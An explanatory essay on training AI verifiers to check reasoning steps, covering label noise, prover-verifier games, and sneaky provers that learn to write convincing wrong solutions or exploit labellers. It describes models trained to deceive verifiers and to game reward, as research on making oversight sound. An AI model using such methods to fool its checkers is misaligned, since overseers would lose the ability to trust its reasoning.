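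Other disagreements are about what words mean. In one ANLI example, a man answering a survey gives all the information he feels comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis is "He gave some of the information he felt comfortable sharing." The model labeled this as entailed, but the writer called it a contradiction because "some" suggests "not all", and both checkers agreed with the writer. In formal logic, though, this confirmed fooling example is a valid step, because anyone who gives all of something (and there is something to give) also gives some of it.

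*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) finds that disagreement in natural language inference comes more from stable differences between annotators than from random mistakes. Adding annotators who share one reading of "some" will make the label look more certain without settling which reading the verifier should follow.

### Judging a step by where it leads

If the correct final answer is known, a program can label steps without anybody reading them. In the usual method, Monte Carlo estimation, a model continues the solution several times from a step, and the step counts as valid if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer.

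Labelling a step by whether a model's continuations from it succeed can produce errors in both directions. A strong model may correct an invalid step later, and a weak one may fail even after a valid step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared such labels with human ones on mathematics, using seven models to write the continuations. The labels matched for only 61% to 67% of the steps. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that valid steps get the wrong label mainly on problems the model rarely solves. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) adds that when very few continuations from a step succeed, they often do so by accident, and the step then acts like a flipped label in training.

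A solution can also reach the correct answer with an invalid step left uncorrected. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), mathematicians checked solutions with correct final answers and found an invalid step in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and 51.8% of those for the hardest competition problems.

The same thing happens in ordinary language. In one step that Weir and colleagues rated 2 out of 5, the conclusion is that erosion best explains the width of the Grand Canyon. This is correct, but the premises are only that the canyon is a landscape that became wider and that erosion can change landscapes.

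Final answers are an even weaker guide when the question has few possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses at random eight times has a 99.6% chance (1 − 0.5⁸) of being right at least once, so nearly every step would count as valid. In the clinic example, if the question is whether the pharmacist can face discipline, every continuation could still answer correctly despite step A's mistake about the auditor.

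Labelling steps this way also takes considerable computation. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) used about 23,040 hours of A100 processor time to label almost a million steps, or roughly 83 seconds per step.

### Stronger models and formal checkers

A stronger model can check the step itself. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, tested this on 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems, after human annotators had marked the first invalid step in each flawed solution. On deduction problems written in English, GPT-5.5 reported an error in 44% of the correct solutions and found the marked step in only 26% of the flawed ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash did better, at about 32% and 37%.

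These rates are for whole solutions, and the correct ones averaged 19 steps. If false alarms on different steps are independent, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected about 3% of valid steps and Gemini about 2%. Both models ran with extended reasoning off. Turning it on raised GPT-5.5's overall score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions, from 50.1 to 58.9 but barely changed Gemini's. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes.

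Some apparent model errors are actually mistakes in the human labels. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) rechecked four datasets that ask whether one text is consistent with another, a task close to entailment. Between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong. When a group of language models gave a different label with over 95% confidence, experts found the original label wrong more than two thirds of the time. Crowd workers with minimal qualifications agreed with each other barely more than chance, so a good model can be a better judge than workers like these.

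The main risk with a model judge is that it may share the verifier's weaknesses, especially if the two have similar training. An invalid step that fools both never enters the fooling set, so that exploit can persist through any number of retraining rounds.

A formal proof checker can decide whether a step is valid, but somebody must first translate the English into formulas. Balcan and colleagues note that even stating an informal problem formally can be hard, and that it's unclear whether formal verification can check the natural-language reasoning of modern models. Their theorems avoid the issue by assuming that every label is correct.

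In the clinic example, a translator who adds nothing to the premises will reject even the correct version of step A, because the premises don't include the fact that the pharmacist and the auditor are colleagues. A translator who adds too much might assume that the auditor also gave a warning, which would make step A valid.

Training on formally verified labels doesn't guarantee that a verifier will check English reasoning well. Sun and colleagues tested FoVer, which was trained on such labels, and it scored 51.5 on mathematics and 23.5 on their own problems. Verifiers trained on other mathematics labels also scored much lower on those problems than on mathematics, so the subject matter may explain more of the drop than the labels do.

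### How valid steps fill the fooling set

Suppose a prover submits 1,000 valid and 1,000 invalid steps, and the verifier accepts 95% of the valid ones and 3% of the invalid ones. A labeller then checks every accepted step, mislabelling 4% of the valid ones and 4% of the invalid ones. The steps the labeller calls invalid go into the fooling set. The table also shows what happens if retraining cuts the false acceptance rate to 0.3% and nothing else changes.

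| | 3% false acceptance | 0.3% false acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Valid steps accepted | 950 | 950 |
| Valid steps in the fooling set | 38 | 38 |
| Invalid steps accepted | 30 | 3 |
| Invalid steps in the fooling set | 28.8 | 2.9 |
| Share of the fooling set that is mislabelled | 57% | 93% |

If a labeller is right 96% of the time, most of the steps they label invalid will actually be valid, because the verifier has already filtered out nearly all the invalid ones. For most of the labelled steps to be truly invalid, the labeller's error rate has to be roughly below the verifier's false acceptance rate, which here is about 3% at first and 0.3% later. The labeller therefore has to become more accurate each round as the verifier improves.

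Retraining on this set teaches the verifier to reject valid steps. If developers give the fooling set the same total weight as the accepted steps labelled valid, 36% of the training weight on valid steps goes to steps mislabelled "invalid". At the lower false acceptance rate, the share is 48%.

Random labelling mistakes would mainly make the verifier less confident about valid steps. Systematic mistakes are probably worse because they are easier to learn. If the labeller rejects every step with an unstated premise, the verifier can learn that rule and reject most everyday reasoning, including the correct version of step A.

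The usual progress measure can hide this damage. In the first column, the labeller marks 6.8% of the accepted steps as invalid. If the retrained verifier rejects exactly the 38 valid steps that the labeller marked invalid and still accepts the same 30 invalid ones, the measured rate falls to 3.1%. This looks like a large gain in soundness, but the verifier has only lost completeness.

A smaller share of the fooling set is mislabelled if the prover submits few valid steps, so an adversary that writes mostly invalid steps gives cleaner data than an honest prover. With 100 valid and 1,900 invalid steps, about 6% of the fooling set is mislabelled if the verifier accepts 3% of invalid steps. This share rises to 41% if the verifier accepts only 0.3%.

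A similar effect appears in old benchmarks that models have nearly mastered. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) relabelled parts of fifteen such benchmarks and found that label noise accounted for more than half of the models' remaining failures on most of them.

### Disputed examples in ANLI

ANLI provides a partial check of this calculation, because Nie and colleagues reported model errors both before and after other workers checked them. Two workers checked each example that had apparently fooled the model, and a third broke ties. If the checkers agreed on a different label from the writer's, their label replaced the writer's and the example could be used only for training. If there was no agreement on a label, the researchers discarded the example.

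| Share of examples written | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model disagreed with the writer | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% |
| Checkers confirmed the writer's label | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% |
| Confirmed share of the disagreements | 62% | 49% | 49% |

Between the first two rounds, confirmed errors fell by 56%, while unconfirmed ones fell by 25%, from 11.35 to 8.52 points. We would expect this from the selection effect, because a better model leaves fewer real errors but the writers' mistakes remain.

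Several other changes could have had the same result. Besides facing a stronger model, writers read new passages, earned more, and had more tries per passage. The extra tries gave them more chances to write ambiguous sentences. The examples may also have become harder to judge, since the checkers' agreement with the writers fell from 86.1% to 84.6% and then 83.9%. The figures are compatible with the selection effect but can't isolate it. To isolate it, the checkers would also have needed to label a random sample of the examples the model got right, to measure how often writers mislabel their own sentences.

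A linguist examined 500 confirmed examples from each round and found that 3% to 4% were still ambiguous or had a debatable label.

### Remedies and what they cost

The remedy that takes the least work is to label the fooling set again, which in the example above requires 67 extra judgements instead of 980. If a second labeller independently makes mistakes at the same 4% rate, and only steps that both labellers call invalid stay in the set, the mislabelled share drops from 57% to 5%. If the verifier accepts only 0.3% of invalid steps, the share is still about 35% after the second labelling, and a third labeller reduces it to 2%.

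Assuming that the two labellers err independently is optimistic, however. If the second labeller repeats half of the first one's mistakes on valid steps, 41% of the steps kept in the set are still mislabelled at 3% false acceptance. Asking the same model again may help even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found strong correlation between repeated verdicts on the same item in every setting it examined, though it covered only seven open models and 250 items. The second labeller should therefore differ from the first, for example a person checking a model's labels.

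Some dataset builders keep only the cases on which labellers agree, which tends to remove the subtle ones. Zheng and colleagues instead added experts, up to five, until three gave the same answer, and discarded about 30% of the solutions in the process. Among the hardest problems they kept, the first three experts agreed on 80% of the correct solutions but only 48% of the flawed ones. Requiring those three to agree would have removed more than half of the flawed solutions.

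Sun and colleagues found a smaller gap outside mathematics. On problems that mix several kinds of logical reasoning, all three annotators agreed on 81% of the correct solutions and 64% of the flawed ones, even after two rounds of exchanging arguments. Part of this gap arises because annotators had to agree on where the first error was, not just that there was one. But training a verifier only on unanimous cases would still expose it mostly to obvious mistakes, and a prover could concentrate on less obvious ones.

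Another option is to leave disputed steps out of the training set. Jacovi and colleagues put their indecisive answers in a separate collection, with all five labels and the annotators' written reasons. This avoids teaching the verifier an arbitrary answer, but gives it no training on how to judge those steps.

Developers should also distinguish real disagreements from labeling mistakes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two human preference datasets in which pure error explained fewer than a quarter of the disagreements, though entailment probably leaves less room for taste. *EVADE* (2025) describes an earlier entailment dataset, VariErrNLI, that added a second round in which annotators judged whether the explanation given for each label supported it. A label without a defensible explanation is probably an error, but good explanations for conflicting labels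 suggest that the step is ambiguous. This check requires a written explanation for every label and another round of reading.

Some methods for noisy labels would undo the corrections that retraining depends on. Xie and colleagues replace a label with the verifier's own score whenever the two differ by more than a set amount. On ordinary mathematics data, this raised their verifier's average score from 44.3 to 57.4. But in a fooling set, every step's correct label contradicts the verifier's score by design. If the verifier scored a step at 0.9 and a labeller correctly marked it 0, this method could change the label to 0.9. Nahum and colleagues avoid this problem by taking corrections from a separate group of models. In their experiments, flipping the labels that those models confidently rejected improved an entailment classifier more than deleting the examples did.

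Whichever remedy developers choose, they can check it by having experts audit a random sample of the fooling set. With fifty steps, they can estimate a mislabelled share of 57% to within about 14 percentage points, which is easily enough to distinguish it from 5%. Sun and colleagues paid $2 for each ten-minute annotation of a whole solution, so three opinions on each of fifty solutions would cost about $300 at their rates, though specialists would charge more.

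Targeted audits find more errors per item checked. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used the pattern of many models' answers to flag suspicious benchmark labels, and 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. But a targeted audit can't estimate the overall error rate, because it checks items that are more likely to be wrong.

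Audits of the fooling set also miss invalid steps that the labeller called valid. In the example, about one of the 913 accepted steps labelled valid is actually invalid, so an expert would have to read around 760 of them to find it. But these steps fooled both the verifier and the labeller, and retraining on them as valid examples strengthens the exploit.

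## Training a prover to write convincing wrong solutions

Grade-school mathematics avoids most of these labelling problems because a program can compare a solution's final answer with the known one almost instantly. Researchers can therefore replace the human writers with a sneaky prover that learns by trial and error. ANLI's writers had at most ten tries per passage, whereas a sneaky prover can be trained for thousands of steps.

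### Why the verifier should commit first

The theory behind this approach treats the loop as a game. In the prover-verifier game of Anil and colleagues, the verifier receives a yes-or-no question and a message from the prover. The verifier's loss falls as it gives more probability to the correct answer, while the prover's loss falls as the verifier gives more probability to "yes", even when "yes" is wrong. The prover therefore does best by making its case easy to check when the correct answer is "yes", but can lower its loss only by deceiving the verifier when the correct answer is "no".

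Each player in this game chooses a whole strategy, meaning a rule for writing messages or for judging them, and the order in which they choose matters a great deal. Suppose the prover commits first and half of the correct answers are "yes". The verifier can then learn what each of this prover's messages indicates. If the messages carry no information, the best verifier always gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, and the prover's average loss (the negative logarithm of that probability) is 0.69. If the messages let the verifier give "yes" a probability of 0.9 half of the time and 0.1 the other half, the average loss rises to 1.20. The prover therefore does best by writing uninformative messages, which Anil and colleagues call the "flood-the-zone" failure.

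If the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, they can get stuck with a verifier that ignores every message, because neither can establish a useful protocol alone. If the verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy, it can choose to always give that question's answer, so the game doesn't produce a general method of checking.

The remaining option is for the verifier to commit to a strategy first, before it sees the question. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader picks its strategy knowing that the follower will make its best reply, and neither can do better by changing. Anil and colleagues prove that, if a complete and sound verifier is available, the verifier-led equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. The verifier makes no errors under such a protocol and the prover cannot obtain a false "yes", so neither gains by changing. Under any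 other protocol, the verifier could lower its loss by switching to a complete and sound rule, because the prover would then do best by sending correct proofs.

A retrained verifier only approximates a Stackelberg leader. The leader anticipates the best reply to its own strategy, whereas the retrained verifier has seen only the attacks on its predecessors. Even in the original experiments, Anil and colleagues looked for equilibria of the simultaneous game, which is an easier problem, so they needed a separate test of soundness. High accuracy during training could mean that the verifier had merely learned the prover's "tell", an incidental feature of its messages that reveals the answer. To rule this out, they froze the verifier and continued to train the prover against it.

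One of their tasks was to judge the colour of a plus sign hidden in a 10-by-10 image. The verifier could see only the parts of the image it chose to look at, and the prover could suggest where to look. The verifier trained in the game rejected essentially all false claims, even when the researchers froze it and optimised new messages directly to fool it. A verifier trained with a prover that always cooperated accepted every false claim. The tasks were tiny, but the same test can be used on language models.

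### An assumption no language model meets

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI adapted the game to written solutions of mathematics problems. Their prover earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, which must be correct in its helpful role and incorrect in its sneaky role. The theory requires that a solution that fits the role always earn more than one that doesn't, and that among solutions that fit, a higher verifier score earn more.

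Their theorem again matches verifier-led equilibria with completeness and soundness. To prove soundness, suppose the verifier gives a positive score to a wrong solution *z* of some problem *x*. The sneaky prover could then earn more by switching to *z* for *x* and keeping its other solutions the same, so the game was not at an equilibrium.

That step relies on the theorem's assumption that the set of possible provers contains *every* deterministic mapping from problems to solutions. If a wrong solution would fool the verifier, some prover in the set writes it. Language models are only a small part of that set. Training also starts from particular weights, and a penalty in the reward keeps the prover fairly close to them, so it may never produce a solution that would have fooled the verifier. So if a trained sneaky prover fails, the theorem does not imply that the verifier is sound. Kirchner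 and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that training is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium.

### The training procedure

The experiments used GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school word problems, along with 100,000 similar problems that ChatGPT generated. The researchers split the problems in half, so that the verifier and the prover never trained on the same ones. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, but the verifier was usually far smaller. Each round had two phases:

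1. The verifier restarted from its original weights and learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem. The solutions came from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each.
2. The prover also restarted from its original weights. A prompt assigned it the helpful or the sneaky role at random, and reinforcement learning rewarded it according to its solution's correctness and the verifier's score. The sneaky prompt asked for a "subtle flaw" that changed the answer and warned of negative feedback if the flaw was too obvious.

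Only the mixture of solutions carried over from one round to the next. Every sneaky prover started from the same weights, so the number of steps it needed in round 4 is comparable with the number in round 1. Old exploits stayed in the mixture permanently, which provided full replay. But the total number of solutions per problem was fixed, so each earlier round's share shrank as new solutions were added.

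Round 0 is a useful baseline because the verifier had not yet had any adversarial retraining. There were no earlier attacks to train on, so it learned only from the original prover's ordinary mistakes.

The verifier's training objective compares pairs of solutions. A 2-point difference in score corresponds to an estimated 88% probability that the higher-scoring solution is the correct one. The scores rank solutions but have no built-in threshold for acceptance, so the results describe how high wrong solutions score rather than a false acceptance rate.

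"Correct" here means only that the final answer is right. Zheng and colleagues found that, in problems this easy, solutions with right answers rarely contain an invalid step. A more serious limitation for a step verifier is that the label doesn't mark where a wrong solution goes wrong. Locating the error would require a different kind of opponent, such as one that corrupts a single known step.

### Why the theoretically correct reward did worse

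Kirchner and colleagues tried two rewards for the two-role prover. Write *V* for the verifier's score of a solution and *m* for the average score of the solutions sampled for the same problem and role. The reward that worked best was:

```
V at or below m:                         -1
V above m, solution fits the role:       V - m
V above m, solution doesn't fit:         -(V - m)
```

The alternative put the role first:

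```
solution fits the role:                  V
solution doesn't fit the role:           -2
```

The alternative satisfies the theorem's two conditions (as long as no score falls below −2), while the reward that worked violates the first. Under that reward, a sneaky prover earns −1 for a wrong solution that scores below average, even though the solution fits its role. It earns more, −0.1, for a correct solution that scores 0.1 above average, which doesn't fit the role. The reward that worked therefore pushes the prover to be convincing before pushing it to be wrong.

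Under the alternative, the sneaky prover soon wrote wrong answers almost every time, but those answers became convincing more slowly. The verifier didn't steadily improve either. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed fell from round 1 to round 3 and started to rise only in round 5.

The likely cause is that the two roles developed different styles. In the verifier's training data, nearly all helpful solutions are correct and nearly all sneaky ones are wrong, so a verifier that can tell who wrote a solution hardly needs to check it. If the helpful prover in the clinic started its steps with "Since" and the sneaky prover started with "Clearly", a verifier could separate them perfectly without working out who warned whom. The next sneaky prover would only have to write "Since the pharmacist warned the auditor, the auditor has met the reporting duty" to get step A accepted.

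Kirchner and colleagues measured the difference in style by training a very small classifier to guess which role had written a solution. With the reward that worked, the classifier was almost perfect by the end of the first round but no better than chance throughout the last one. With the alternative reward, it could easily tell the roles apart in every round. These results are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it, because the researchers tuned the solution mixture for the successful reward and reused it for the other. *Prover-Verifier Games for AI Control* also finds that verifiers in the ordinary game can rely on style and then fail on new data. It proposes showing the sneaky prover the helpful solution before the sneaky prover writes its own.

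Anyone running the loop can easily replicate the small classifier. If it can separate valid from invalid training examples, the verifier can probably separate them using the same superficial features, as hypothesis-only models do with entailment data.

### How hard the verifiers were to fool

During the first few rounds, the sneaky prover's wrong solutions came to score at least as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The sneaky prover needed more training steps in each later round, but training in the helpful role might have slowed it down, because the two roles share one set of weights. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate provers only to attack frozen verifiers from each of five rounds.

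They used three attacks. Two rewarded a sneaky prover using the formulas above. These counted as successful once 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and the verifier scored those wrong solutions as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct solutions from the same round. The third attack rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, without assigning it a helpful or sneaky role. It succeeded if the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, which would mean that training for a high verifier score no longer led to correct solutions.

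The result depended heavily on the verifier's size, which the table gives as a fraction of the prover's pretraining compute.

| Verifier size | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Joint training was unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 | Fresh attacks kept succeeding until round 4 |
| 1/100 | No fresh attack succeeded after round 0 within 8,000 steps |
| Equal | Joint training did not make the verifier more robust from round to round |

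The verifiers at 1/100 are the best evidence in this literature that retraining can do more than remove a single exploit. The attackers started fresh, two of them had a different reward from the one used in training, and they had thousands of steps to find a new exploit. At 1/1,000, the same procedure took several more rounds to reach the same result.

The smallest verifier may have been unable to check solutions. Against it, the prover answered a question about a father's age with long padding ("Let us define some useful concepts") and a total of 385 dollars. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover the same size as its verifier can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes because the two are so similar. They can't rule out poor settings as the cause in either case. But if the similarity explanation is right, a developer who uses a copy of the prover as its verifier has picked an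 unfavourable size.

The finding that no attack succeeded is weaker than it sounds, because the two role-based attacks counted as successes only if their wrong solutions scored as high on average as correct ones. If only one in ten of the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as a typical correct one, the average could still be well below the target, and the attack would count as a failure. Yet a prover with ten independent tries would have a 65% chance of getting at least one such solution past the verifier.

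The researchers also tuned the share of solutions from each round, using the 1/1,000-size verifier and choosing shares by whether robustness increased across rounds. The upward trend at that size is therefore partly a result of the tuning. The other sizes used the same shares without further tuning, so their results avoid this problem but may understate what the method could achieve.

Kirchner and colleagues say their attacks were far from complete. They did not try attacks that use the verifier's internal weights, or the prompt-based tricks people use to jailbreak language models. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a short summary of the same work, makes stronger claims. It says an exploit stops working once it enters the next round's training data, and that training ends when the sneaky prover can no longer convince the verifier. That stopping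 point shows only that one kind of attacker failed within its budget.

### Training against an attacker with no role

The whole training loop can also be built on the attack that rewards only the verifier's score. In this variant, the prover trains until fewer than 20% of its answers are right. The verifier then trains on a balanced sample of correct and incorrect solutions from all stages of that decline. No solution comes from a prover assigned to be wrong, so correct and incorrect solutions should differ less in style. This variant also resembles ordinary reinforcement learning against a verifier, where a prover drifts towards errors only because they score well.

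The prover generally took longer to go wrong in later rounds, and verifiers between about 1/300 and 1/100 of its size gained the most. But when Kirchner and colleagues attacked these verifiers with the two sneaky rewards, robustness increased in only some cases. The attackers came from the same model family and worked on the same kind of problem, differing only in their reward. Progress against one attacker is therefore unreliable evidence of progress against another, even a similar one.

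In a further test, each verifier had to pick the best of *n* solutions, half of them correct. Later verifiers chose a correct one more often, both in this variant and in the main experiment. In the main experiment, each verifier judged solutions from the helpful prover of its own round, which had been trained to convince that verifier. The improvement is therefore a combined result of the prover and verifier, and some of it may come from clearer solutions rather than better checking.

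### Subtler errors and human readers

The sneaky prover's mistakes changed over the rounds. OpenAI gives the example of a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover set the problem up correctly but claimed that 5 × 9 = 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, did the rest of the arithmetic correctly, and got 75.

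A calculator would catch the first mistake but not the second. The second attaches a number to the wrong relationship, as step A attaches the duty to the wrong person, and is about as close as grade-school mathematics comes to an error of entailment. If these examples are typical, retraining pushes the sneaky prover from errors specific to arithmetic towards the kind that matter in ordinary language.

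To look for a trend beyond single examples, Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate short portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. The flaws evidently came to occupy a smaller part of each solution, but GPT-4, a much larger model, could still find them.

Whether people could find the errors in convincing wrong solutions is less certain. In the main human study, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements, with 45 seconds for each solution. As training went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and considerably more likely to be right. According to OpenAI, a prover trained only for correct answers led people to make nearly twice as many errors. But the wrong solutions in this study came from a helpful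 prover or the comparison models and were not written to mislead, so the study provides little evidence about how well people detect deliberate deception.

The evidence on attacks comes from an earlier pilot with ten contractors and a one-minute limit. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions was fairly high at first and declined over the rounds. But the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so their accuracy may also reflect practice, which would have raised it on later rounds, or fatigue, which would have lowered it. The direction of the bias is therefore unknown. The same pilot found no significant change in accuracy on solutions from the variant without roles. The evidence that exploits of a small verifier also become harder for people to detect is therefore weak, although the study's abstract makes the claim without this caveat.

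### Letting the verifier ask questions

In all these experiments, the prover writes and the verifier only judges. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) let the verifier ask questions before it decides. In the clinic example, the verifier could ask the prover for the premise that the auditor warned somebody. No such premise exists, so the prover would have to invent one or change the subject, and either response is easier to catch than the original swap of roles.

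Hammond and Adam-Day also object that the equivalence Anil and colleagues prove applies only to a verifier that never accepts a false claim. They argue that it breaks down once the verifier may make occasional errors, partly because the original game minimises an *average* loss. If 1% of a clinic's cases depend on who warned whom, accepting every false claim in those cases adds at most 1 percentage point to a verifier's overall error rate, but its soundness error, which is set by the worst case, is 100%.

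Their version of the game therefore has the verifier minimise its worst-case errors:

(highest error rate on any true claim) + (highest error rate on any false claim)

If this sum is below 1, the verifier accepts every true claim more often than it accepts any false one. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the approximate equilibria led by the verifier are then the same as the protocols that meet this standard. They also describe a version with two provers who cannot communicate, which lets the verifier cross-examine them. Training to this standard is hard because finding the worst case means searching over every possible claim. Their experiments minimised the average error instead.

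In the larger experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a Python program met an English description after talking to a more capable prover. For each problem, the researchers took two solutions written by people and had GPT-4o-mini insert a small bug into one of them, typically by changing about seven characters. They used test cases to confirm that the bug made the solution wrong. GPT-4o acted as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Both trained for eight rounds, restarting training each round on all the earlier conversations.

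The question-asking protocols, with one prover or two, raised accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. To estimate worst-case performance, Hammond and Adam-Day ran each test program ten times and counted the ones the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols reduced this count, and the one with two provers reduced it the most.

The comparison somewhat overstates the protocols' advantage over the lone verifier. The training data included only conversations in which the verifier had decided correctly, and since the lone verifier rarely accepted anything at first, this selection made it accept even less often. When the researchers corrected for this by sometimes replacing the verifier's decision with the true label, the lone verifier's accuracy rose a lot, while the protocols' accuracy changed only slightly. The correction did improve worst-case performance for every protocol.

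A bigger limitation for judging soundness is that nobody searched for bugs that would fool the verifier. GPT-4o-mini inserted the bugs once, before training, and the prover could only argue about them. The ten runs also used the provers that had trained alongside the verifier. A new attack on a frozen verifier, like those on the mathematics verifiers, would be a stricter test.

### Separating the solver from the explainer

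Training a prover to write checkable solutions made it worse at mathematics. On the benchmark used by Kirchner and colleagues, the helpful prover reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a prover trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee avoid this loss by using two models. They train a solver only for correct answers, then keep it fixed while a translator learns to rewrite its solutions in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answers. A sneaky version of the translator receives the correct answer and writes a convincing argument for a different one.

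Kim and Lee used Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters as the solver and translator, and a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion as the verifier. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, the solver with its translator got 56.9%, and a prover trained in the ordinary game got 22.3%. The ordinary prover could not reason privately before writing its proof, which they suggest might explain part of the difference.

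With this design, a developer no longer has to give up accuracy to get a checkable prover. It is less clear whether the verifier becomes sound. The only evidence is that the sneaky translator progressed more slowly in the second of two rounds, and the tests included no separate attackers or human readers.

The faithful translator loses reward for presenting a wrong answer from the solver convincingly. This could train it to add stylistic cues when an answer seems wrong, and the verifier could learn to rely on those cues instead of checking the proof. A sneaky translator would leave them out. The small style classifier described above could test for such cues if it were trained to separate the faithful translator's correct proofs from its incorrect ones.

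### Beyond grade-school mathematics

Few of the later versions move closer to ordinary language. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) applies the game to classification. A helpful prover and an adversarial one each choose which concepts to show the verifier, which then names a class or declines to answer. Its training balances naming the right class from the helpful prover's concepts against not being misled by the adversary's. A step verifier could also use the option to decline, because it could refuse disputed steps without calling them invalid. But this adversary can only leave out true information, while a prover that writes English can also add false information, which makes its attacks much harder to enumerate.

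No published experiment seems to have run the full procedure on ordinary-language entailment. The main obstacle is labelling, because every solution the prover writes during training needs a label before the prover can be rewarded. An attack of 8,000 steps, with a batch of solutions at each step, produces far too many solutions for people to label, so a model would have to label them.

That changes what the sneaky prover learns, because it is rewarded for solutions that the verifier accepts and the labeller calls invalid. A valid step that the labeller wrongly rejects can meet both conditions. Since the verifier already accepts most valid steps, such a step may be easier to find than an invalid one that fools the verifier. Suppose the labeller rejects any step with an unstated premise. The prover could then earn its full reward by writing valid steps that don't mention that the pharmacist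 and the auditor are colleagues. In the earlier calculation, 4% of valid steps got the wrong label by chance. Training would steer the sneaky prover towards such steps, and the next verifier would learn to reject them.

As a safeguard, a second labeller whose verdicts never affect the prover's reward can check a sample of the successful attacks. If it labels a growing share of them valid, the prover is exploiting the first labeller, and developers should stop the round before the attacks enter the verifier's training data.

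## Training an opponent to corrupt single steps

When an opponent rewrites one step of a correct solution, the developer knows which step changed and how. Labels on whole solutions don't provide this information. The developer still has to confirm that the new step is wrong, because the rewrite may be a harmless paraphrase. Two systems have trained such an opponent alongside a step verifier. Both work on mathematics, but they confirm the mistakes in quite different ways.

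### A rewriter against a critic

In *SPC* (Self-Play Critic), Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one copy as the opponent and the other as the verifier, which they call a critic because it writes a short critique before giving its verdict.

Both copies first learned their roles from PRM800K, which contains 800,000 model-written math steps labeled by humans, including many pairs of correct and incorrect steps that continue the same partial solution. GPT-4 explained how to turn the correct step of each pair into the incorrect one using one of five kinds of error, and the opponent learned to imitate about 13,000 of these explanations. The critic learned from about 21,800 critiques whose verdicts matched the human labels. The claim that the method needs no manual step labels therefore applies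 only to the games that followed.

Each game runs like this:

1. A third model, the solver, writes a solution with the correct final answer, and the program picks one of its steps at random.
2. The opponent chooses a kind of error and rewrites the step.
3. The solver finishes the problem several times from the original step and several times from the rewrite. The rewrite counts as wrong only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the rewrite.
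4. The critic reads the problem, the earlier steps and the rewrite. If it accepts the rewrite, the opponent earns +1 and the critic −1. If it rejects the rewrite, the critic earns +1 and the opponent −1.

The opponent loses a point for each rewrite that fails the solver test, and those rewrites never reach the critic. When Chen and colleagues left these failures out of the opponent's training data, only 12.1% of its rewrites passed the test, compared with 21.5% before any games, presumably because the mildest rewrites are the easiest to get past the critic. The critic's training data includes unaltered correct steps, so the critic can't do well by rejecting every step.

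### What the solver test misses

The solver test is a form of Monte Carlo estimation, so it can mislabel both valid and invalid steps. It doesn't count an invalid step as wrong if the solver recovers from it even once or if the error doesn't affect the final answer. The opponent loses a point for such errors, so it learns to avoid them, and the critic gets no training in catching them.

The test can also count valid steps as wrong, especially since about 90% of the training data came from problems that the solver had answered correctly in only one or two of four initial attempts. If the solver succeeds at that same rate after a valid rewrite, and the test uses four continuations, all four will fail between 6% and 32% of the time, and the valid step will enter the data as an error. Using 16 continuations would reduce this risk to 1% at most, but each extra continuation also gives the solver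 another chance to recover from an invalid step.

### When the opponent was too weak

Chen and colleagues tested the critic on 1,700 correct and 1,700 incorrect steps from ProcessBench, the benchmark that Zheng and colleagues built with expert labels. The critic's average accuracy was 70.8% before the games and 76.8% after one round.

For the second round, they first let the updated opponent attack the updated critic, as the loop requires. The opponent won only 13.2% of those games. After the critic was trained on the results together with the first round's data, its accuracy was only 72.0%, so most of the first round's gain was lost.

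They fixed this by sending the updated opponent against the original critic, and it won 32.5% of its games. They then retrained the original critic on the data from both rounds, and its accuracy reached 77.7%. They argue that a critic learns little from one-sided games, just as people improve at chess by playing opponents of similar strength.

Labelling mistakes could also explain the drop, because mislabelled valid steps make up more of the fooling set when the critic accepts few invalid ones. If 5% of the rewrites that pass the solver test are actually valid and the critic accepts all of them, they make up 15% of the opponent's wins when it wins 32.5% of games, but 38% when it wins 13.2%. Experts could tell the two explanations apart by checking about fifty wins from each pairing for valid steps.

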